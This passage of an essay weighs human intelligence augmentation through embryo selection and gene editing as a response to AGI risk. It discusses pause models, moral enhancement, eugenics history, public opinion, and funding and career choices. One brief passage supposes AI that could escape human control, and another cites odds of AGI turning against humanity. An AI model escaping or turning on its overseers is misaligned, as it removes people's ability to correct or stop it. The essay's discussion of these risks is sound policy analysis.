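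He also expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, because researchers can then study the real system. He suggests moving quickly to that point and then perhaps pausing briefly before full deployment. In many versions of his model, the best pause at that stage lasts between a few months and a few years, which is much too short for augmented children to grow up.

The argument for augmentation assumes a different pattern of progress, in which ordinary researchers achieve little and augmented ones later achieve a great deal. Bostrom's basic model can represent this too. Suppose that waiting 50 years for augmented researchers would cut the risk to 10%, and that nothing else would reduce it. At his constant death rate, 29% of people now alive would survive until the launch. The average person could expect about 29 years of life before it and 361 after it, or 390 in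 total. Launching today would give people more years only if the risk today were below about 72%. That threshold falls to about 42% under Bostrom's middle assumption, which is that people value each year of life 3% less for every year they have to wait for it.

Anyone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares should therefore prefer the 50-year wait, even if they care only about people alive today, but someone who thinks the risk is 20% should not. The number of deaths during a pause matters, but whether to wait depends mostly on how dangerous AGI would be without a pause.

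Counting future generations makes a long wait look better. Bostrom showed in 2003 that even very long delays can then be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk. In a forum post introducing the 2026 paper, he says he left this consideration out for length and that it would matter to an overall judgement. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström strongly objects to the omission. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He also wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches a superintelligence.

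Bostrom's practical objections to pauses are harder for supporters of augmentation to answer. Developers might move to less cooperative countries or work in secret. If chips and algorithms kept improving, dangerous AI might eventually run on ordinary computers, where no government could control it. Enforcing the pause might require a powerful surveillance state, and a temporary ban might become permanent. Most of these dangers grow as a pause gets longer, and augmentation needs one that lasts for decades.

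The prospect of augmentation might also help before any augmented child grew up, by making people less eager for AGI. Bostrom's model includes a similar effect. If people became confident that medicine would soon slow ageing dramatically, they would have reason to wait longer for AGI, even before the treatment existed. But augmentation would produce researchers who might find such a treatment after 2060, too late for most people who are already old. It is therefore a weak substitute for AGI for the people who would gain most from AGI arriving early.

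### Faster methods and help from AI

If a method worked on adults, existing alignment researchers could volunteer for it and wouldn't have to learn the field afterwards. In the example with a median of 12 years and no pause, having the plan ready in 25 years instead of 40 would lower the risk by about 3.4 percentage points, three times as much as having it ready in 40 years instead of 50. But developing a method for adults could take decades.

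Another proposal is to wait for better AI and let it develop augmentation. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AI designed specifically for biotechnology might speed up the work. For germline methods, this wouldn't save much time. If AI halved the ten years of laboratory research before the first births, the first augmented researchers would start work in about 2055 instead of 2060.

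AI could help more with adult methods, but developers would still have to test them on people. Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of AGI would quickly lower death rates, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach large numbers of patients. Reaching large numbers matters less for augmentation, since augmenting a few hundred researchers might be enough. But the trials might take even longer, because regulators would want strong evidence of safety before letting anyone alter a healthy brain.

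A superintelligence could presumably develop augmentation much faster than people could. But if the superintelligence were safe, somebody would already have solved the alignment problem, and if it were unsafe, augmentation would come too late. Using AI to speed up augmentation can therefore reduce the risk only if there is a period when AI is good enough to do the biology but can't yet escape human control.

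That period could be short. Halstead thinks it quite unlikely that more than five years would pass between the Automated Coder and AI that matches top experts at almost everything, after accounting for AI speeding up chip design and production. Without a pause, a child conceived at the start of those five years would be about four years old at the end.

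## Who would be augmented, and what that could do to society

Even if augmented people arrived in time, premise C would fail if they or the societies around them behaved badly enough. Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* illustrates the worry with a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength. The change would be a disaster unless the child also gained an adult's self-control, in which case not much would go wrong. Methods that target IQ could likewise make people more capable without making them wiser.

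### Intelligence without better character

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu published an influential version of this argument in 2008. They wrote that causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good, and that scientific progress gives ever smaller groups the means to kill millions. Among billions of people, a few will want to use those means. Augmentation would speed up science, so more people would have the means sooner. They saw this as a reason not to augment intelligence without also providing moral enhancement, which uses drugs, genetic changes or other methods to improve people's motives. They thought moral enhancement should be compulsory if anyone developed a safe and effective kind.

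A simple formula shows why they wanted it to reach everybody:

chance of at least one attack in a year = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here N is the number of people able to carry out a catastrophic attack, and p is each person's chance of doing so in a given year. If N is 1,000 and p is one in 100,000, the chance of an attack is about 1% a year. In an earlier example, giving 45 IQ points to 1% of people produced 51 times as many people with IQs above 160. If N grew by the same factor, the chance of an attack would be about 40% a year. Moral enhancement that worked perfectly on 90% of these people would still leave it at about 5%.

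These invented numbers leave out any improvement in defences. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, denies that harming is easier than helping. He cites Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who in 2009 overpowered a man trying to set off a bomb on an airliner carrying 290 people. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, answer that most drivers could plough into a crowd on any day, while hardly anyone gets Schuringa's chance to save so many. Someone who destroyed all life would also prevent everything good that might have followed, and nobody can guarantee that life continues. Persson and Savulescu's argument is stronger, and it also applies to AGI, since one reckless group could cause a disaster however careful the others were.

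Harris is more persuasive about delay. He argues that moral enhancement may never work well, and that during the wait people die of diseases that faster science might have cured. Persson and Savulescu reply that they called scientific progress worse only "in one respect" and never asked anyone to put cognitive enhancement on hold. They want research into both cognitive and moral enhancement, partly because finding a way to improve people's motives may require faster science. Fenton had made this point against them in 2010 in *The perils of failing to enhance*, and Gordon and Ragonese later made a similar one in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*.

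Fenton also thinks they undervalue the benefits. They compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain. She answers that the gain is not small for someone living with disease or crop failure, and that refusing to augment anyone could be fatal too. For example, she thought humanity would almost certainly fail to solve climate change with its present abilities. She was too pessimistic about ordinary engineers, who have since cut the cost of solar electricity by about 90%. But premise A1 is the same kind of claim about alignment, and anyone who accepts it has to count the danger of leaving human intelligence at its present level.

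Persson and Savulescu list AI among the technologies that could destroy life on Earth, but their argument suits weapons better, because the usual fear about AGI is that well-meaning people will build it by mistake. Harris makes a related point, citing the astronomer Martin Rees's warning that a global village will have its global village idiots. Moral enhancement wouldn't help much with mistakes, because a kinder founder who believed that her company would halve the risk of extinction would still start it.

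Harris expects greater intelligence to improve behaviour by itself, because prejudice and other vices often rest on false beliefs. Persson and Savulescu reply that people frequently know what is right and don't do it. Hinton's career supports their point, since he kept working on AI while expecting governments to misuse it. Benson-Tilsen adds that alignment research in particular needs patience, humility and the sanity to think about frightening things for years, and that these traits depend less on IQ than technical skill does.

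One remedy is to change character and intelligence together. Riccardo Zucco, commenting on the forum post by TsviBT, suggested that a charity could offer free augmentation to anyone who also accepted a moral upgrade. *Genetic enhancement as a cause area* discusses selecting embryos for high intelligence and low scores on the "dark tetrad" (narcissism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism and sadism). Genetic scores for personality are still weak, though, and people disagree about what a better character is. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* (Specker, Focquaert and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 85 articles and found enough debate over whether people could reach a consensus on this to make it one of six categories. A dictator might consider obedience part of good character, and Benson-Tilsen says he would oppose any work on a genetic score for it.

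Selecting for intelligence alone could also unintentionally change character. Benson-Tilsen cites a 2018 study by Jeanne Savage and colleagues that found genetic correlations between intelligence and autism (0.25), depressive symptoms (−0.27) and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (−0.36). If these correlations held at the extremes, the ten-standard-deviation rise in his worked example would raise the genetic score for autism by 2.5 standard deviations and lower the score for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder by 3.6. Most of these correlations look benign, but nobody has observed how shifts that large affect a person.

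### Chosen people or anyone who wants it

Benson-Tilsen assumes that augmentation would be open to everyone, although giving it only to trustworthy people would seem to avoid many of these problems. He thinks keeping an effective method from the public would be wrong in most circumstances and would justifiably cause a lot of conflict, so a restriction probably wouldn't last. Reprogenetics is also the most likely method, and parents already use embryo screening to avoid disease. Society would have a strong claim to equal access once the expensive early stages were over. The case for augmentation is also stronger if it lowers the risk from AI even when anyone can have it.

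Restricting who is augmented also works less well than it sounds. Suppose that 2% of volunteers would abuse great power, and that interviewers reject 80% of these people and 10% of the others. A group of 500 accepted volunteers would still include about two abusers, probably the ones best at hiding it. The interviewers, or whoever employed them, would also hold a great deal of power. With germline methods, they could interview only the parents, and the children might turn out quite differently.

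With open access, a million augmented people might include 20,000 who would abuse power, but also 980,000 who could resist them. Those 980,000 would be a good defence against a coup, which needs many people to cooperate or at least give way, but a poor one against AGI if one small group can build it in secret and a single failure kills everyone. Restricted access therefore makes tyranny more likely, while open access increases the number of people who might build AGI. Anyone who shares Benson-Tilsen's assumptions about AGI should worry about that increase at least as much as about tyranny.

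Access would be limited at first. Benson-Tilsen agrees with a critic that the earliest users would be "weird rich people", though he expects eggs grown from stem cells to make the technology cheaper than IVF is now. The benefits would also differ by ancestry, because most genetic studies have recruited Europeans. Alicia Martin and colleagues reported in 2019 that genetic scores for a range of traits explained about 78% less of the variation in people of African ancestry than in Europeans. If the same held for IQ, using the 12% score to choose the best of ten embryos would gain about 2.7 points for people of African ancestry, instead of 5.7.

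A small early cohort could be dangerous even if its members meant well. Benson-Tilsen worries that they might form a close community, come to share mistaken ideas about AGI and stop checking one another. The public might trust them too much and let them build AGI. Ordinary people would find it harder to tell when someone much cleverer was lying or wrong. Spreading the first cohort across many countries and families would help, and so would increasing the intelligence gain gradually from one generation to the next.

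### Who would go first

People who use a controversial technology early may be unusually willing to break rules. Adults who augmented themselves might tend to be reckless or overconfident, and parents who augmented their children might distrust regulation or expect the children to serve a cause. Governments that ignored international pressure over augmentation might also ignore it over AI. Benson-Tilsen lists all these possibilities and adds that persecution might make augmented people selfish or nihilistic.

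The effect on children could be moderate on average but still matter at the extreme. Suppose both parents are one standard deviation above average in their willingness to break rules, and 40% of the variation in this trait comes from inherited genes whose effects simply add together. Their children would average 0.4 standard deviations above the mean. About 5.5% of them would be more than two standard deviations above it, compared with 2.3% of children generally, before counting anything they learned at home.

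This selection would weaken as augmentation became legal and common, much as IVF did. Bans strengthen it, because the people who still pursue augmentation are those willing to travel, lie or break the law, as He Jiankui did.

Willingness to break rules isn't always bad for AI safety either. At AI companies, helping to build AGI is the norm, and employees who resign or warn the public are breaking it. The greater worry is that parents would have augmented children for a purpose. A couple who chose strong augmentation because they wanted their daughter to solve alignment, or to found an AI company, would be assigning her a job before she was born. Benson-Tilsen says augmented children can and should do what they want with their lives, but he would have little say in how most of them were raised.

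### Discrimination, rivalry and distraction

Tom Douglas's *Moral Enhancement* (2008) summarises two common social objections, that more intelligent people might take other people's jobs or discriminate against them for being less intelligent. The forum commenter titotal put the second more starkly in a reply to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing that discrimination and atrocities have followed whenever one group has seen another as genetically inferior. He argued that if Bulgarians adopted augmentation and Romanians banned it, Bulgarians would come to look down on Romanians and treat them accordingly. He added that Benson-Tilsen might want to avoid this but wouldn't control how people used the technology.

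Benson-Tilsen answered that he wasn't very worried, because augmented children would vary so much that no clear line would separate them from everyone else. He is right about the overlap if augmentation is weak. If one group gained 3 points, a random member would outscore a random outsider only 56% of the time. With a 45-point gain, that would rise to 98%, and the line would be fairly obvious. But even overlap may not offer much protection. People have persecuted neighbours of similar ability over religion or language, and in titotal's example a passport would be enough to mark the group.

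States might compete as well. Zucco expects dictatorships to impose traits that make their populations more competitive, and democracies to feel forced to follow. Benson-Tilsen points out that such regimes could already force people to use IVF and genetic testing, and as far as he knows they don't, though he concedes that the temptation would grow as the methods improved. He suggests international rules barring states from forcing their subjects to have children, or to have children with particular personalities, and he would like a liberal democracy to develop the technology first. Germline methods are also slow, which gives some protection, because a government that wants an advantage within ten years will get more from computer chips.

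A bitter political fight over augmentation, within or between countries, could do damage much sooner. Benson-Tilsen notes that it could use up the attention and goodwill needed for an agreement on AI. People might also stop caring about the long term if they felt that augmented people would soon decide everything.

Computer scientists signed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, and so did the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. The Catholic Church opposes IVF as well as choosing embryos for intelligence. If campaigners presented a halt to AI as the first part of a plan to raise human intelligence through embryo selection, they could lose allies they need. Yudkowsky and Soares seem aware of this risk, since they ask opponents of augmentation to support the halt anyway.

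### Eugenics

Eugenics was a movement to improve human heredity by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people in its name during the twentieth century, many of them poor, disabled or not white. Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000, and its eugenic ideas contributed to mass murder.

Some critics think advocates of augmentation are reviving this history. In March 2026, a commenter called huw told TsviBT on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to use evidence to do the most good, that the movement's leaders should loudly condemn race science and all forms of eugenics. He argued that each new discussion undermines the movement's health work in poorer countries and drives away people from groups that suffered under eugenics. Because of the history, he thought this happens even if nobody mentions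 group differences. He doubted that anyone in the community had the tact to discuss the subject without doing harm.

huw also linked to earlier disputes on the forum and to two posts at Reflective Altruism, a blog by the philosopher David Thorstad. Sharing *Human Biodiversity (Part 4: Astral Codex Ten)*, a post from one of Thorstad's series, Evan Gaensbauer (2024) describes "human biodiversity" as a modern version of race science that has interested prominent people in or near the effective altruism and rationality communities. The critics' concern is partly about who gathers around a project. Biopolitical Times' *Natalism and Hipster Eugenics* likewise connects effective altruism and longtermism with wealthy people who promote having more children.

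Benson-Tilsen replies that he wants couples to make their own choices and opposes eugenic policies, such as paying certain kinds of people to have or not have children. He says his interest is in differences between individuals with and without a given gene variant, not between ancestry groups. He also wants disability organisations and other critics to help decide how society uses the technology. Veit, Anomaly and colleagues (2021), in *Can ‘eugenics’ be defended?*, argue that people spend too much effort on whether to call such practices eugenics and too little on whether they are right. (Anomaly now works for the embryo-ranking company Herasight.)

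Parental choice differs from state coercion, so augmentation need not repeat the worst of the past. That difference doesn't address huw's point about reputation, which depends on how people react, and it doesn't guarantee that choices would stay free.

### Pressure and consent

Parents can be under heavy pressure even when no law requires a particular choice. Benson-Tilsen gives the example of a racist society in which parents feel pushed to choose lighter skin for a child. Competition can also create pressure. *The Ethics of Genetic Enhancement* discusses positional goods, whose value depends on having more than other people. If every family paid for ten extra IQ points, their children would still compete for the same number of places at the best universities. Intelligence isn't only positional, because everyone gains when somebody invents a vaccine. But a couple who would prefer to leave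 their child's genes to chance might still fear putting the child at a disadvantage.

A government that believed only augmented people could prevent extinction would have a strong reason to push couples into having augmented children. To guard against this, Benson-Tilsen wants a "motivational firewall" between his private reason for working on reprogenetics and what he proposes to society. The technology would have to be worth having for the parents and children, and nobody could use the benefit to humanity to justify coercion. This rule is sensible, but it limits what the plan can promise, because parents choosing freely might want a healthy child who is somewhat cleverer than average, while he hopes for many people seven standard deviations above average.

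Children can't consent to being augmented. Defenders point out that no child consents to being born, or to a school or a religion. For ordinary embryo selection, they can also cite the non-identity problem, made famous by the philosopher Derek Parfit. If the parents had chosen a different embryo, this child would never have existed, so it is hard to say the choice made her worse off. Editing an embryo is different, because a mistake can injure a person who would otherwise have been healthy. Strong augmentation by any method would also make the first children subjects of an experiment that nobody could stop once it had begun.

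Zucco raised the concern that people, who now blame chance for their traits, could in future blame their parents, either for what they chose or for choosing nothing. He suggested concentrating on methods for adults, who can decide for themselves. Benson-Tilsen agrees that the resentment is probably real, but says he would accept it to give his own children the benefit. He would welcome adult methods but thinks they are speculative and hard to speed up. He also favours starting with more parental freedom and regulating later if something goes wrong, since a society that forbids a choice never finds out how it would have turned out. That approach works for problems that show up in one generation and can be corrected in the next, but it is poor protection against AGI, which would leave no next generation to make the correction.

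### What the public thinks

Benson-Tilsen estimates that public opinion splits roughly 45 to 55 on reprogenetics for preventing disease and 30 to 70 on using it to raise intelligence. Survey results differ considerably depending on the method and the wording.

| Survey | Disease | Intelligence or education |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2018, US, changing a baby's genes | 72% call it appropriate for treating a serious condition present at birth, 60% for lowering lifetime risk | 19% call it appropriate |
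| Pew, 2020, median of 20 countries and territories, changing a baby's genes | 70% for a condition present at birth, 60% for lifetime risk | 14% |
| Meyer and colleagues, 2023, US, improving a child's chance of attending a top university | Not the subject of the question | 38% would probably screen embryos, 28% would probably edit them |
| Furrer and colleagues, 2024, US, screening embryos | 77% approve for physical illness, 72% for psychiatric illness | 36% approve for behavioural traits |

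Americans seem more comfortable with choosing among embryos than with editing them. In the survey by Michelle Meyer and colleagues, 17% had moral objections to screening and 38% to editing. Support for editing against disease looks weaker when people can say they are unsure. In a Pew survey from late 2021, 30% of Americans thought widespread gene editing to reduce babies' risk of serious disease would be a good idea for society, 30% thought it a bad idea and 39% didn't know. Adult augmentation had less support, with 13% saying widespread use of brain chips for faster thinking would be good and 56% saying it would be bad.

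Attitudes also vary widely between countries. In India, 64% of people told Pew in 2020 that changing a baby's genes to make it more intelligent would be appropriate, more than four times the median. If governments follow public opinion, the division between countries that titotal fears becomes more likely.

A first cohort of augmented children could be born wherever the technology was legal, even if most people disapproved of it. If 38% of American parents were willing to screen embryos and a tenth of them did, their children would make up almost 4% of births. Where voters accept screening for disease but not for intelligence, a government might allow only screening for disease. Clinics would then already have the equipment and DNA data to rank embryos by intelligence, but only parents willing to break the law would get a ranking.

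## What the argument implies for careers and funding

Someone who accepts only part of the argument still has to decide what to do about it. A donor could pay for augmentation, for alignment research or for a campaign to pause AI. A student has to choose a subject years before anyone knows which of these will matter most. Both have to contend with financial incentives, which at present draw gifted people strongly towards capabilities research.

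### Why gifted people go where they do

In 1991 the economists Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny tried to explain why talented people start companies in some countries but in others go into work that mainly redistributes existing wealth. They argued that able people choose the work that pays most for being better than others, whether or not it benefits anyone else. Those rewards are largest where one person's decisions affect a huge business, and where an employer can tell who is good and pay accordingly. They also found that countries where more students chose engineering grew faster, and countries where more chose law grew more slowly. This is weak evidence of causation, because a fast-growing country also has more jobs for engineers.

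Capabilities research fits their description of well-paid work. A researcher who makes a popular AI model 1% cheaper to run saves her employer money on every question customers ask, and the employer can measure the saving quickly. If an alignment researcher makes human extinction less likely, eight billion people benefit without paying for it. University biologists depend heavily on grants, and American ones can't use federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos, because Congress has banned such funding in every annual budget since 1996.

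Suppose a capabilities researcher adds $20 million to her company's profits and earns $5 million, but also raises the chance of extinction by one in a billion. With eight billion people alive, that is eight expected deaths. At $10 million a life, roughly the figure American regulators use, the harm comes to $80 million, and neither she nor the company pays any of it. Her work is useful, since customers want the product, but it also harms other people, like a factory that makes good steel and poisons a river.

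Economists usually want to tax a factory for the harm it does to others. In 2017, Benjamin Lockwood, Charles Nathanson and Glen Weyl studied how taxes could similarly influence career choices. They found that taxing all high incomes would improve people's choice of profession only slightly, while taxes and subsidies aimed at particular professions could do far more, although their estimates were very uncertain. No government taxes capabilities research in this way. Donors can subsidise the alternatives, but one $100 million signing bonus of the kind Altman described is at least 25 times the size of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's augmentation round.

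### Augmentation, alignment research or a pause

Benson-Tilsen would rather donors gave their next dollar to a global ban on AGI research, to augmentation, or to both, than to alignment research, mainly because he thinks more money for alignment basically doesn't help at the moment. Writing as TsviBT, he called this preference a controversial opinion, though he suspected that Yudkowsky and Soares would agree. According to Mother Jones' *Creating baby geniuses to thwart the AI threat?* (2026), he concluded after seven years at MIRI that he wasn't smart enough to solve alignment, and he doesn't think anyone else is either. He is now unsure whether augmented people would solve it or would instead make the world safe some other way.

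Zucco, replying to him, saw augmentation as a "secondary strategy", worth some money as a hedge in case AGI comes late. Zucco thought working on alignment directly was more practical than raising people who might do so later. Another commenter, David T, doubted that a donor could find a specific project to speed up, since the research is slow, expensive and spread over several sciences. Benson-Tilsen conceded to Zucco that augmentation shouldn't become a top priority immediately, but he wanted some people in effective altruism to investigate whether it deserves much more investment.

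A rough calculation shows how far the ranking depends on a donor's beliefs about timing and difficulty. About 600 people do technical safety research. If each costs $200,000 a year, doubling their number for one year would cost $120 million. With λ at 0.5, the field would do 1.41 years' worth of work in that year. If each year of alignment research lowers the risk by one percentage point, as guessed earlier, the extra money would lower it by 0.41 points.

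Nobody knows how much sooner the same $120 million would bring augmented researchers, but suppose it is one year. In the earlier example with a median of 12 years until AGI, having them ten years sooner lowered the risk by 1.1 points, so one year would lower it by about 0.11 points.

| What the donor believes | Augmented researchers one year sooner | Alignment field doubled for a year |
|---|---|---|
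| Median of 12 years until AGI, no pause | 0.11 points | 0.41 points |
| Median of 6 years until AGI, no pause | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| A 30-year pause comes first, then as in the top row | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| As in the top row, but alignment research achieves a tenth as much | 0.11 | 0.04 |

Alignment research leads by nearly four to one in the top row and by more than twenty to one if AGI is likely to come early. Augmentation leads if a long pause is coming or if present alignment research is almost useless. Benson-Tilsen believes that present alignment research is almost useless and that AGI may well be far off. Mother Jones reports that he puts the odds of AGI turning against humanity by 2050 at around 20%.

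Spending the same $120 million on a campaign for a long pause would do about as much good as doubling the alignment field if the campaign raised the chance of a pause by two percentage points and the pause lowered the risk by 20 percentage points. Whether a campaign could raise the chance that much is a guess about politics. But a pause would also make augmentation more than five times as valuable, so someone who favours augmentation has a strong reason to support a pause.

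Rafe Kennedy, who gave $7,000 to Benson-Tilsen's organisation, made this argument in a comment on the Manifund fundraising page *accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses*. He thinks the best hope is to stop developing AI for a long while, and that somebody has to prepare for "winning the peace" afterwards. If sufficiently intelligent people came of age in time, he would expect the risk to fall by about half. But he also suspects that von Neumann was more intelligent than the people who first worried about AI and might still have become a capabilities researcher.

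Another supporter, Kaarel Hänni, thought people should keep making themselves smarter indefinitely and not try to build a friendly superintelligence. Benson-Tilsen agreed with much of this as a long-term vision but saw a practical difficulty in stopping AGI research everywhere, which means persuading vast numbers of people, whereas ten geniuses in a basement could in principle solve alignment. If no pause happens and AGI turns out to be hard to build, a solution to alignment would still be urgent.

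The table compares very large grants, but a small one might achieve more in augmentation because so few donors fund it. If money has the same diminishing returns as researchers, an extra $3 million speeds up a field that spends $3 million a year as much as an extra $120 million speeds up a field that spends $120 million. But Benson-Tilsen says in *A basic case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project* that large research fields already work on gene sequencing, gene editing and reproductive technology. He thinks only the harder steps between today's methods and strong reprogenetics are neglected, so a $3 million budget understates how much is already going into the problem.

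There is also some evidence that AI safety could use more money. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund on its grants several times. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (thezvi, 2025), he recalled struggling to find worthy applications in 2021. By 2025 there were more good ones than the fund could fully support. However, he was judging policy work and other causes as well as alignment research, and a good application doesn't guarantee a useful result.

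Donors who want more intelligent people may also have a much cheaper option. Tyler Kolota, a commenter, told TsviBT that the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, a charity that works against lead poisoning, can raise IQ for less than a dollar per point. If that is right, $3 million could give a million children three points each. If their average IQ started at 100, with the usual spread, about 41 more of them would score above 160. If it started at 90, which may be closer to the truth in poor countries, only two or three more would.

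Benson-Tilsen replied that, if the figure is true, removing lead should be a high priority too. He added that removing lead is a one-time gain, and that he wants many more extremely intelligent people than it could produce. His reply is reasonable if alignment needs people more able than anyone now living. But if people as able as some now living would be enough, lead removal looks like the better use of money, because it works now and hardly anyone objects to it.

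### Biologists and machine-learning researchers

Trained scientists can't change fields as easily as donors can redirect money. Suppose a stem cell biologist is ten times as productive in reprogenetics as she would be in alignment research, and a machine-learning researcher is ten times as productive in alignment as he would be in reprogenetics. Even someone who thinks augmentation is three times as valuable as alignment should want the machine-learning researcher to work on alignment, where his contribution is worth 10 units instead of 3. Augmentation would have to be more than ten times as valuable as alignment before he should retrain.

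Retraining also takes time that he may not have. A doctorate and a few years in another researcher's lab would keep him from leading his own research until the late 2030s. He could contribute to alignment or policy work before AGI arrives, even if some of the shorter forecasts are right.

For the biologist, the realistic alternative to reprogenetics is usually other medical research. Switching to reprogenetics would mean slightly less progress against disease but take nothing away from AI safety, so she can reasonably choose augmentation even if she considers it a long shot. She could do the most good in neglected areas, such as the epigenetics of eggs and sperm or ways of selecting whole chromosomes, and the least in ranking embryos, where companies already compete. Benson-Tilsen says universities are under pressure to avoid unnecessary controversy, so saying openly that she wants to raise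 intelligence may count against her. The same laboratory skills are useful for treating infertility, so she could work on that instead if augmentation doesn't work out.

The ranking matters most for people who have not yet specialised. To choose between biology and computing, an 18-year-old who is equally good at both has to guess when AGI will come.

### Redirecting researchers now

Branch B depends on fewer gifted people working in capabilities research, and campaigners can work on that without waiting for a new generation. In the earlier example, 200 of the million people with IQs above 145 worked on AI safety. Doubling that million would add another 200 if the share stayed the same. Persuading one more in every 5,000 of the existing million to join them would also add 200, and might take only a few years. But persuasion can't produce anyone more able than the people now living, so it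 can't replace augmentation if alignment needs such people.

Benson-Tilsen recognises that what gifted people believe about AI matters, as well as how many of them there are. He has said that if very bright children turned out to be growing up much more enthusiastic about AGI, he would be significantly less motivated to work on reprogenetics and would give much higher priority to influencing what such children think.

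Career advice is the gentlest way to redirect people, but its effect is hard to measure. MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, surveyed its former participants in 2024. Most respondents were doing alignment work, and very few were working on capabilities. But they had all applied to an alignment programme, so we can't tell from the survey how many would have gone to build AI without it.

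Advisers also disagree about whether someone worried about AI should take a job at an AI company. Supporters point out that safety researchers need access to the most advanced models, as in the 2026 experiments on automated alignment research, which involved Anthropic. Critics answer that a respected safety team makes a company look responsible and helps it recruit.

In 2022 the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours published anonymous answers from experts, who disagreed about whether people who want to reduce existential risk from AI should take jobs that advance AI capabilities. In 2024, after OpenAI had lost many of its safety researchers, the LessWrong writer Raymond Arnold urged 80,000 Hours to stop advertising any jobs at the company. 80,000 Hours continued to list safety and security roles there.

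Whether someone's work brings AGI closer depends largely on the job. A security engineer who stops thieves from copying a model does little to speed up AGI, but an engineer who makes training more efficient does speed it up, even if she privately fears it.

People who already work at AI companies can resign. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he believed refusing would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After journalists reported the terms, OpenAI released former employees from such promises. His refusal made it easier for others to speak, but there is no sign that it slowed the company's research.

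Employees have more influence when many act together. In 2018 about 4,000 people at Google signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the American military analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided within months not to renew the contract, but the Pentagon continued the project with other companies. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, enough to stop the company, threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman as chief executive. He was back within days.

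AI company employees wrote another letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July 2026. It is too soon to tell whether it has slowed anything, and its effect will be hard to separate from other pressures on the companies. The earlier cases suggest that employers listen when they believe the signatories will leave. Project Maven also shows how easily other companies can take over work that one company gives up, so a letter is likely to slow AI only if it affects several companies at once or leads to a law.

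### Who pays for augmentation

The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to spend $2 million to $4 million on augmentation in 2026, the same range as for climate change and for animal welfare, out of a total of $20 million to $40 million. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) put the previous year's total at $34.92 million. Companies and charities could apply for technical research or for philosophical work on how people should use the technology. Applications closed on 8 July, and the fund expected to announce the awards by the end of November.

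Benson-Tilsen is one of the round's recommenders, who assess applications and advise on which to fund. He has said he isn't very interested in projects whose best plausible outcome is a small gain in intelligence, so the round is more likely to support research towards strong augmentation.

Tallinn's money comes partly from AI. Shapira (2026) reports in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* that Tallinn led an early investment in Anthropic and is one of its largest shareholders. Shapira, who also recommends grants for the fund, divides Tallinn's priorities into restricting AI, for example through liability laws and limits on training, and "constructive" efforts such as enhancing collective intelligence. Tallinn therefore treats augmentation as one of several bets, much as Zucco recommended.

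More money of this kind may be coming. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) described a new platform where donors can coordinate their giving, with about $20 million expected in its first round. He anticipated a wave of donations from people who could sell shares when Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Some of these donors will want to reduce the risks from AI, but people who made their fortunes at companies racing to build AGI may be especially likely to think that augmentation will come too late.

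The Berkeley Genomics Project, which Benson-Tilsen founded in late 2024, is tiny by comparison. It publishes research on possible methods, argues for reprogenetics in public and organises conferences, one of which drew more than 100 people in June 2025. On Manifund he asked for up to two years' salary for himself, plus money for researchers and events. The project has since received the minimum funding it needs to keep going, and he suggests that anyone considering giving more than $20,000 might also look at funding the science directly. If the project fails, he thinks the most likely outcome is that nothing especially useful happens.

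Private investors have more to spend. The start-up Nucleus raised $3.5 million in an early funding round led by Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, about as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's whole augmentation round. Preventive, the company working on heritable editing, announced $30 million in funding in 2025. Mother Jones lists Altman, the investor Marc Andreessen and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, among the industry's other backers. It also repeats a market-research firm's claim that such start-ups received $36.5 billion in 2024. That is more than 10,000 times what Nucleus raised in its round, so the firm was probably counting a much larger industry.

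Companies have good reason to develop eggs grown from stem cells, because infertile couples would pay for them. They have much less reason to fund the later steps, such as testing whether repeated selection is safe, because no clinic could sell the result for many years. Donors who want strong augmentation could do the most by funding those later steps.

Several funders have told Benson-Tilsen that they won't support reprogenetics because AGI is coming too soon. He thinks funders who give this reason should put a probability on it. Suppose one funder sees a 90% chance of AGI within 20 years and another sees a 40% chance. The first then has a 10% chance of AGI taking longer, and the second has 60%. If augmentation helps only when AGI takes longer than 20 years, it is worth six times as much to the second funder. It is reasonable for the first to decline, since they could expect more from alignment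 or a pause, but "too soon" is a poor reason for the second to do so.

For a funder who expects AGI early, the medical benefits aren't enough to justify funding this work. One reader of *A basic case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project* noted that many of the diseases in question would strike 50 to 80 years from now, when AGI might have transformed medicine. Benson-Tilsen answered that AGI would more likely have killed everyone by then. On either view, a child born in the 2030s with genes that lower her risk of heart disease would get little benefit from them at 70.
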